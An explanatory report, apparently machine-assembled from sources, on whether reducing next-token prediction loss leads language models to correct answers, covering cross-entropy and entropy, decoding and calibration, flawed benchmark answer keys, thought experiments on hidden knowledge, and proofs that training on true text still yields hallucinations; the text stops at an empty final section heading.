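# Whether reducing next-token prediction loss yields correct answers from language models

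## How language models are trained to predict text, and what counts as a correct answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts that writing better. People then ask the finished model questions and read its output as an answer. The score that guides this training, the next-token loss, measures only how well the model predicts text. This report is about whether lowering that loss also leads to more correct answers, and under what conditions.

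### Tokens and the probability of an answer

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in an introduction to the method. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) worked with one model, OLMo 2 1B, which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, its tokens average 4.79 characters.

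Nobody has to label the training text, because the target for each prediction is the next token in the text. A chunk of five tokens yields four predictions, each made using only the tokens before the target: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on.

To produce an answer, the model repeats this step. It assigns probabilities to the next token, a selection rule picks one, and that token joins the text from which the model predicts the one after. The probability of the whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability, which Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes out as a product:

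$$q(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L} q(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question, the y's are the tokens of the answer, and q stands for the model's probabilities. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Each factor takes the earlier tokens into account, so the rule does not treat the tokens as independent.

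That figure is for one exact string, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The chance that a model answers Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all such wordings. Researchers can't list them all, so they estimate the sum by sampling many answers from the model and counting how many mean Paris.

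### The next-token loss

For every token in the training text, the loss records minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.25 costs −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693. A probability of 0.01 costs 4.605, so a model pays heavily for treating as nearly impossible something that then happens. The next-token loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average over all N predictions:

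$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect this average, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this step across the whole body of text.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the probability of an answer can be calculated from its total loss, and vice versa. The three tokens above have losses of 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223 nats, which add up to 1.02, and e to the power of −1.02 is 0.36, the probability of the whole answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, start from this relationship but caution that the loss developers track is an average over all the tokens in all the training documents, and that different documents have quite different losses. A model could improve its average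 by getting better at predicting recipes and sports reports while its answers to chemistry questions stayed the same.

### Why the loss cannot fall to zero

Suppose that in some body of text, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 75% of the time and "Sydney" 25% of the time, and treat each name as a single token. These frequencies are the source distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the process that wrote the text produces each continuation. A model that assigns these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.562 nats, and no other pair of probabilities gives a lower loss. A model that assigns 0.5 to each city has an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that assigns 0.99 to Canberra and 0.01 to Sydney has an average loss of 1.159 nats, because its loss is 4.605 nats whenever the next token is "Sydney".

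The same split holds for any text. Writing p for the source distribution, the expected loss has exactly two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y)}_{\text{expected loss}}=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy of the source}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The KL divergence is the extra loss that results when a model's probabilities differ from those of the source. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the example, it is 0.13 nats for the even split and about 0.60 nats for the overconfident model. Training can reduce only this part of the loss. The entropy is a property of the text, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes it to the many ways a human writer could continue at any point. The paper also notes that we can't tell from the loss alone how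 much of it is entropy and how much is KL divergence.

For real text, the lowest possible loss is well above zero. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 short stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. That is roughly one bit per character, in line with the estimate Claude Shannon obtained by having people guess the next letter of a passage. The 2.56 figure is an upper limit on the entropy, because it also includes the model's remaining KL divergence from the true distribution of text. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss per character was higher for poetry than for web pages or Wikipedia, and that loss on web pages was still falling even with about ten thousand characters of preceding text.

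The loss has a minimum above zero, but this does not mean the error rate must have one too. Majumdar gives the example of a programming task with a complete specification. Many programs satisfy it, differing in variable names, layout or method, so the next token remains uncertain even if every program works. Much of the entropy of text comes from harmless variation like this. Some comes from disagreement about facts, such as whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, and the loss measures both kinds of uncertainty in the same way.

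In the Australian example, the formula has no term for the fact that Canberra is the capital. If the frequencies in the text were reversed, the model with the lowest possible loss would give Sydney a probability of 0.75. The loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text. Sebastian Raschka makes the same point about the training data, which supplies the next token but no label for factual correctness. Truth can affect the loss only through what writers tend to write, which is why the usual argument for expecting correct answers from good prediction starts from hypothetical text that answers every question correctly.

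### From probabilities to answers

Decoding is the process of choosing tokens from a model's probabilities, and the method used affects how often the answer is right. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that matches the source distribution above would answer Canberra every time under greedy decoding and Sydney a quarter of the time under sampling, with the same parameters and loss.

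Most systems that sample also use a setting called temperature. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), this amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of Canberra rises from 0.75 to 0.9. As T approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, and at high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely. Developers may also restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p). *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that none of this changes what the model has learned.

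Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but in longer answers this may not produce the most likely answer overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.3, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4.

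A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. For free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues draw many responses to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They also give a reason to expect next-token training to produce calibration. If a model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, simply lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and training should find such an easy correction. This argument defines accuracy as agreement with the text, so on a topic where the text is mostly wrong, it gives no reason to expect the model's confidence to match how often its answers are true. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measures miscalibration by sorting answers into ten equal groups by confidence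 and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the small model Qwen3 4B, the gap was 16 percentage points across seven tasks.

A model can also be calibrated even when it does no better than chance. If it gives each option on four-way multiple-choice questions a probability of 25%, and is right a quarter of the time, it is perfectly calibrated.

When a model may try several times, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. Small chances add up quickly. An answer with a 5% chance on each draw turns up at least once in twenty draws 64% of the time. To estimate pass@k for one problem from K draws of which M succeeded, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard formula:

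$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{K-M}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

With two successes in ten draws, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 0.53.

A person with a question usually wants one answer, though, and pass@k does not identify which of the k answers to trust. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives the top-rated one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that the selected answer cannot be right more often than pass@N, because no scorer can pick a correct answer that the model never produced, and that only a perfect scorer reaches this limit. A high pass@k therefore shows that the model can produce correct answers, but how often users receive them also depends on the scorer.

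### From base model to released model

Pure text prediction produces a base model, and everything after that is post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with expert answers, and it keeps the same next-token loss, as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward. The model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects what people prefer, or what a second model predicts they would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that can test the answer, for instance by running code. Neither reward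 is based on matching the frequencies in a body of text, so the next-token loss no longer describes the goal of training at this stage. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

### Three meanings of "correct"

In the plainest sense, an answer is correct if it is true. Most users want true answers, but truth is hard to measure at scale. Published accuracy figures nearly always measure something narrower, which is whether the answer matched a reference answer or passed a checking program.

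Reference answers come from benchmarks, which are collections of test questions with an answer key. The keys contain mistakes, sometimes many. The research group Epoch AI maintains a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems by expert mathematicians. Its page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from older datasets in newer benchmarks whose makers had assumed the old labels were correct. It also found questions with no single best answer. If a model gives a true answer with high confidence and the key is wrong, the model is marked wrong and looks overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, reports that such flaws bias measurements of both accuracy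 and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Automatic checkers can grade answers without an answer key, but they also make errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used programming benchmark, in which a model's code counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so working code failed unless it happened to use the same name. An earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve these 138 problems consistently, so the share of flawed problems across all 500 in the benchmark is probably lower. Tests can also pass incorrect code, since a program may fail on an input that no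 test covers.

The strictest checkers are proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. But people or AI can still make errors when translating a problem into Lean's formal language. For a benchmark based on 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing project, had AI write the other 18, and warned that some might contain errors. If a statement is wrong, Lean will still accept a valid proof of it, but that proof won't answer Erdős's original question.

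## What a perfect predictor of ideal text would answer

The simplest argument that better prediction should bring correct answers starts from ideal text, in which a correct answer follows every question. Given a question, a perfect predictor of that text would continue as the text does, with a correct answer.

No such text or model exists. The argument is still a good place to start, because it depends on five premises that can fail separately:

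1. The text answers its questions correctly.
2. The model's probabilities match the source distribution.
3. The user's question resembles questions in the text.
4. The output procedure turns the model's probabilities into a right answer.
5. The model can see, or infer from what it sees, whatever the author knew that bears on the answer.

To see why the conclusion follows from all five, write x for the question and the text before it, y for an answer, and θ for everything relevant that the author knew but did not put on the page. The source distribution averages over θ:

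$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{\theta} p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)$$

By premise 1, an author in situation θ writes only answers that are correct in that situation. By premise 5, the visible text determines every part of θ that affects the answer, so the sum includes no answers to a different situation. Premises 2 and 3 make the model's probabilities for this question equal to p. Every answer the model could produce is then correct, and premise 4 requires only that the output procedure pick one of them, which both sampling and greedy decoding do. The choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters only if one of the other premises fails.

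### When some of the text is wrong

Suppose now that 60% of texts name Canberra as Australia's capital and 40% name Sydney. The perfect predictor gives the same 60/40 split. The table compares it with a model that gives Canberra 99%, first for this text and then for text with the shares reversed.

| Texts naming Canberra | Model's probability for Canberra | Loss (nats) | Correct when sampling | Correct with greedy decoding |
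|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.673 | 60% | always |
| 60% | 0.99 | 1.848 | 99% | always |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.673 | 40% | never |
| 40% | 0.99 | 2.767 | 99% | always |

In both cases the model with the higher loss gives the better answers. If a developer continued to train the 99% model on the 60/40 text, its loss would fall from 1.848 towards 0.673, and the accuracy of its sampled answers would fall from 99% towards 60%.

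Greedy decoding amounts to a majority vote among the writers, so it works only on questions that most of them get right. Even then, it can fail if the correct writers word their answers differently. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, 30% of texts begin the answer with "Canberra", 30% with "It's Canberra" and 40% with "Sydney". The most likely first token is then "Sydney", even though most writers gave the correct answer. The shares also depend on the prompt. If encyclopaedias nearly always name Canberra and casual posts do so half the time, a prompt that reads like an encyclopaedia will make Canberra more likely. Experiments with mixed text can test how much trained models use such cues.

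The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) that predicting text well is different from getting the truth right. Millidge expects the two to improve together at first, since a model that has learned nothing about the world predicts badly, but expects later gains in prediction to come from modelling people's mistakes more exactly.

### When the model or the question does not fit

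A model that only nearly matches ideal text can still give few wrong answers, because the total KL divergence over an answer limits how often a sampled answer can be wrong. But training may not bring the model that close. *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the usual training objective leads to a model that makes errors even when the training data contain none.

Premise 3 is needed because the loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the text. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, so two models could both be perfect predictors and give opposite answers to a kind of question no author ever wrote down.

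Millidge's example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even if a model had learned enough to solve alignment, the best prediction would still be a remark that nobody has a solution, because that is what people write today. Rewording the prompt as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much. Millidge points out that text on today's internet that begins this way probably comes from a discussion of prompting or from an eccentric forum.

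### What the author knew and the reader cannot infer

A model trained only on true statements can still learn to assert falsehoods. Suppose the training text holds thousands of conversations in which a customer asks what is on the menu and an employee who has read it answers truthfully. The answer is tacos in 30% of the restaurants, cheeseburgers in 25%, and something else in the rest. If a perfect predictor of this text has to answer in a new restaurant without seeing the menu, sampling produces "Tacos are on the menu" 30% of the time and "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" 25% of the time. Greedy decoding produces the tacos answer in every such restaurant. "I don't know" has a probability close to zero because the employees in the training text always knew the answer.

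AI researcher Leo Gao described this problem in 2021 in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate recorded experts. Sampling from the sum over θ is equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then answering exactly as someone who had observed it would. The output doesn't show that the fact was guessed. Because the experts already had the information, they rarely needed to ask for it, and the model asks only as often as they did.

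This is consistent with the argument that next-token training produces calibration. The model's probabilities are calibrated, since answers with a 30% probability are correct for 30% of restaurants. But the model words each answer with the certainty of an employee who has checked, and a user who reads one answer doesn't see its probability.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives a smaller example. After "I went out with my friend Mr.", even the best predictor can do little more than favour common surnames such as Smith. Alexander says models guess because training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones. Only the first half is true of next-token loss, which heavily penalizes probability placed on the wrong name. The loss rewards declining to answer only when the text's writer declined too.

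A second error can follow once the model has made its guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert playing. The model is a flawless predictor. It gives each box a ½ probability of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

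Then the model has to play, without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random. In the records a chosen box always held the prize, so the model now predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is ½. It has treated its own choice as evidence from someone who knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their correction is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a), which must leave beliefs about the hidden arrangement unchanged:

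$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

They also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, two of three runs settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs came to favour the best one. Three runs are few, but the arithmetic explains the result. If the model counts its choices as evidence, picking a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay out should cut those odds to a third, so choosing a machine and losing doubles them.

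In a conversation, the model's choices are the words it has already written. Once it has written that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it predicts the rest of the conversation as if a well-informed employee had said so. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said tacos. They expect this error to be small when the rest of the text reveals what the author knew, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't find out more. Their remedy is to have the model choose during training, then have an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal the right choice, and score the model on the probability it gave that choice. Recorded text isn't enough for this, because the expert is no longer available. They left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

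*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) calculates the effect of a hidden fact in a very simple case. A string of 0s and 1s comes from either a process that strictly alternates or a fair coin. Suppose the string has alternated so far, and an ideal predictor assigns the alternating process a probability of 0.9. It then gives the next alternating digit a probability of 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. If the coin produced the string, the correct probability was 0.5.

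Changing the temperature does not fix this. At a temperature of 2, the 0.95 falls to 0.81, which is still too high for the coin, and the error rate on strings that do alternate rises from 5% to 19%. Outside evidence, such as a retrieved document, does help, but it reverses the predictor's belief only if its reliability exceeds the probability the predictor assigns to that belief. If the predictor gives alternation a 90% probability, evidence that is right 80% of the time and favors the coin lowers that probability only to 69%. Corielli calls the predictor overconfident, which is fair for the single string, but across all strings that lead it to the same belief, the symbol it favors does come next 95% of the time.

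Authors also leave out reasoning, as when someone works through a calculation on paper or with a calculator and publishes only the result. *Process vs. Product* describes what a model learns from such text as "The Destination, Not The Journey". In this case the visible text determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited computation would get it right and premise 5 would hold. A real model does a limited amount of computation per token. If that isn't enough, it spreads its probability over several plausible numbers and writes one of them without qualification, as the author did. Gao treats this as the same problem as a missing fact, since a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will use a calculator too rarely. Training text that shows the working divides the calculation into steps small enough for the model to predict.

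### Whether predicting real text requires understanding the world

Real text contains errors, so a perfect predictor of it would sometimes give wrong answers. Debate about such a predictor has mostly been over how capable it would have to be.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in March 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever was optimistic. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he replied. He argued that what people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor has to learn about those. It could then extrapolate to someone wiser than any of the writers, and a user could ask it what such a person would do. Sutskever thought this should work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. Earlier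 that month, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he had called text "a projection of the world".

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2026) assumes that hidden concepts generate the tokens, and proves that under mild conditions next-token training leads to internal representations that approximate the logarithm of those concepts' probabilities. This gives some mathematical support to Sutskever's view of what a model can learn. It gives less support to the claim that the model will answer correctly, because the hidden causes of text include writers' mistaken beliefs. If a model detects that a writer believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should give "Sydney" a higher probability.

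*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training on human writing does not limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but predicting the primes requires factoring the product, which is far harder. Similarly, a predictor has to anticipate the result reported in a scientific paper, which the researchers could learn only by running the experiment. Predicting which mistake a person will make also takes more ability than making it.

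In the last example, a predictor able to foresee the mistake would still write it, because doing so lowers the loss. The argument is about how much ability perfect prediction would take, so it doesn't change the 60/40 answer about Australia's capital.

Several replies to Yudkowsky accepted that the task of prediction is not capped at human ability but doubted that much follows about real models. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would reward. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the difficulty of that task reveals nothing about their abilities. Kulveit added that the easiest way to predict a systematic human error is often to copy the process that produces it, which would make the predictor partly an imitator.

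Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't measure the program's skill. Christiano wanted to know whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by predicting how they reason. He suggested comparing the model's direct prediction of the outcome of a news story with the forecast it produces by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about that outcome. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, which reaches correct conclusions for the same reasons that people do. He expected this to remain an empirical question until well after AI had transformed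 the world.

In the same thread, a commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on human chess games would play like a human and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that if the game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user could begin with a line saying that White wins and get superhuman play. Stating the outcome first does change the prediction task, but it raises a problem that Ortega and colleagues identified in 2021. The user chooses which outcome to state, but the model treats it as evidence about hidden facts. "White wins" is partly evidence that Black was weak, so the model may predict moves that beat weak opponents, even though the prompt doesn't make the real opponent any weaker.

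A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* criticized the post for defending only the modest claim that the training task is prediction, while its title made a bolder claim about what the trained system is. The reviewer also thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text.

The debate resumed in 2026 when the journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, objected to commentators who describe chatbots as mere word predictors. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned and was elected to Congress in 1887. Web text usually does not follow a question with its answer, so premise 1 fails here even if nobody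 has written anything false. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour of current systems to post-training. GPT-2 is weak evidence for so broad a claim because it predicts text very poorly by present standards, and Piper acknowledges this limit of the demonstration. A stronger base model would invent less, but the same pattern in web text would still favour continuing the sentence over answering the question.

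Alexander makes a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Prediction shaped the model without dictating what it computes, just as evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about either when they do arithmetic. Alexander cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the helix. This is good evidence, at least for one narrow task, that the model does more than count which words tend to follow which. It has little bearing on whether the model's answers are true, since a model could use equally elaborate computations to work out which wrong answer a writer would give.

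Sutskever has become less optimistic about the results. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he called the models' ability to generalize "inadequate", though he suspected reinforcement learning and poor data selection were the causes.

### From perfect predictors to trained models

The five premises guarantee correct answers. The Canberra example is a counterexample to the claim that lower loss always brings more correct answers, and the menu example shows that perfect prediction of true text is not enough for them. Because these conclusions come from thought experiments and don't depend on how any actual model behaves, we can't use them to determine how often writers are wrong, how much a typical prompt leaves out, or how close training comes to a perfect match.

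A perfect predictor's answers are least informative about models that are good but imperfect, as all existing models are. Suppose ideal text contains two questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Model A gives each right answer a probability of 0.6. Model B gives one right answer 0.99 and the other 0.364. Both models have an average loss of about 0.51 nats, but under greedy decoding Model A answers both questions correctly and Model B only one. Experiments are needed to determine which of these patterns training tends to produce.

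## Proofs that training on true text still produces false statements

Learning to predict true text perfectly would take far more text than anyone can collect. Actual training text leaves out most of what its authors could truthfully have written, and several theorems describe the errors that this gap alone causes. The theorems assume that nothing in the training text is false.

The first proof came from Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence about someone called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the restaurant had good reviews. A model that predicts text well should give some probability to new sentences like this, because people write them. But if the model generates one, it will almost certainly be a hallucination (a plausible false statement presented as fact), because false sentences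 of this kind vastly outnumber true ones and no rule separates them. Kalai and Vempala call such details arbitrary facts, as opposed to systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow a rule that a model can learn.

That first proof covered only text generated without a question, by a model that had no way to decline. *Why language models hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in September 2025, extends the proof to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know", and includes the earlier result as a special case. The revised version was published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

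### Turning a text generator into a classifier

The 2025 proof divides all plausible strings of text into a valid set V and an error set E. An answer with even one falsehood belongs to E, and "I don't know" belongs to V. The source distribution p assigns zero probability to E. The model's distribution is q, and its error rate is q(E), the chance that a string it generates is false.

Now imagine a different task, called Is-It-Valid. Someone draws strings, half of them from the source and half uniformly at random from the errors, and a classifier has to label each one valid or erroneous. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It labels a string valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is what each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Nobody has to run this classifier. The proof needs it only because its mistakes put a floor under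 the generator's mistakes:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The calibration term δ = |q(T) − p(T)| is the difference between the total probabilities that the model q and the source p assign to T, the set of strings above the threshold.

The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is to accept an error because the generator gives it a probability above the threshold. Each such error adds more than 1/|E| to the generator's error rate but only half of 1/|E| to the misclassification rate, because errors make up half of the test and are weighted equally. This accounts for the factor of two. The second is to reject a valid string because the generator gives it too little probability. If the source puts, say, a fifth of its probability on strings below the threshold, a calibrated model also puts about a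 fifth of its probability on them. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

Suppose the source contains the birthdays of 1,000 people, each stated equally often and in a fixed format, and the training text covers 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid strings and 364,000 errors. A model memorizes the 800 birthdays but learns only the names of the other 200 people, so it spreads the remaining fifth of its probability evenly over all their possible dates. Each of those strings gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier labels them all erroneous. It is wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up a tenth of the test. Doubling that gives 20%, and subtracting |V|/|E| lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points. The calibration term is zero because the model and the source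 both give 80% of their probability to the memorized strings. The guaranteed minimum error rate is therefore 19.7%, and the model's actual rate is 19.9%.

If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, no model trained on this text can expect a lower loss on new text. A model that only repeats the 800 sentences makes no errors, but its loss becomes infinite when new text mentions one of the other 200 people.

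### Why training makes the calibration term small

The bound would mean little if δ were usually large. *Why language models hallucinate* shows that it should be small at a minimum of the loss, using an adjustment with a single parameter. Multiply the probability of every string in T by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they again sum to one. A share p(T) of the source's text gains ln s in log-probability, and every string pays for the rescaling, so the expected loss becomes

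$$L(s)=L(1)-p(T)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,q(T)\bigr)$$

The slope of this function at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If the source assigns T a probability of 80% and the model assigns it 70%, the slope is −0.1, so raising s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when s is about 1.7, where the model also assigns T 80%. A model with a nonzero δ could reduce its loss by adjusting s, so training should bring δ to zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

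The loss in this derivation is the expected loss on new text from the source. A model that fits its training text too closely can have a low loss on that text but a large δ.

A small δ is also a weak condition. It concerns only one threshold, and δ is zero for a model that gives every string the same probability, even though such a model has learned nothing. This weakness makes the theorem stronger, because the theorem applies to more models, but it also means that a small δ is not evidence of a good model.

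Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, classify confident hallucinations as a form of *mis*calibration, which seems to contradict Kalai and Vempala's title. The disagreement is mostly about what "calibrated" means. For Kalai and Vempala, a calibrated model generates statements about as often as the source does. Hu and colleagues distinguish four senses, and the one that applies to hallucination is whether confidence reflects correctness. The model in the birthday example correctly gives each possible date for an unknown birthday a probability of 1 in 365. But when it samples one of those dates and states it without qualification, the reader sees a confident false answer.

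### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound to real text requires knowing how often the source will state a fact missing from the training text. The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all other answers. For each question, the source gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know".

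Answers missing from the training text cannot have influenced the model, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training ended. On questions the training text never answered, the classifier's labels will therefore be right half the time on average. This makes the misclassification rate at least about half the share of new text that answers such questions.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate this share, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Count the examples that appear exactly once and divide by the total. To see why this works, set aside one training example at random. It is new compared with the rest exactly when it appears only once, so the fraction of such examples estimates how often the next one will be new. *Why language models hallucinate* adapts the estimate by leaving out the "I don't know" examples and calls the result the singleton rate, sr. With N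 training examples, any training method gives, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, 364 for a birthday. The paper's summary of this result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives less, and how much less depends on the amount of text. The table assumes a 20% singleton rate and δ = 0. Its last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which constructs a calibrated model and limits its error rate from above.

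| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Maximum for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The two limits are nearly equal with a hundred million examples, so the 20% figure is a good approximation for large amounts of text, but it is considerably higher than what the theorem guarantees with a million.

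The constructed model memorizes every answer in its training data, including the singletons, which appear only once. All its errors concern people whose birthdays never appear there. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many such people there are. A real model may also fail to learn a fact from a single mention, which would add errors not included in the theorem's count.

The constructed model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text helps so little. The model declines to answer each question as often as the source does. If authors give a person's birthday 70% of the time and decline 30% of the time, a calibrated model that has never seen the date will decline 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%. In Leo Gao's menu example, the model's admissions of ignorance also reflected what the authors knew.

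We don't have a singleton rate for facts on the web as a whole. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about who ate what and where might appear only once. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generates. They also cite minutes of public meetings as an example, and note that developers remove duplicates from training text. Kalai and colleagues add obituaries, where an ordinary person's dates may be printed only once.

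### What escapes the bound

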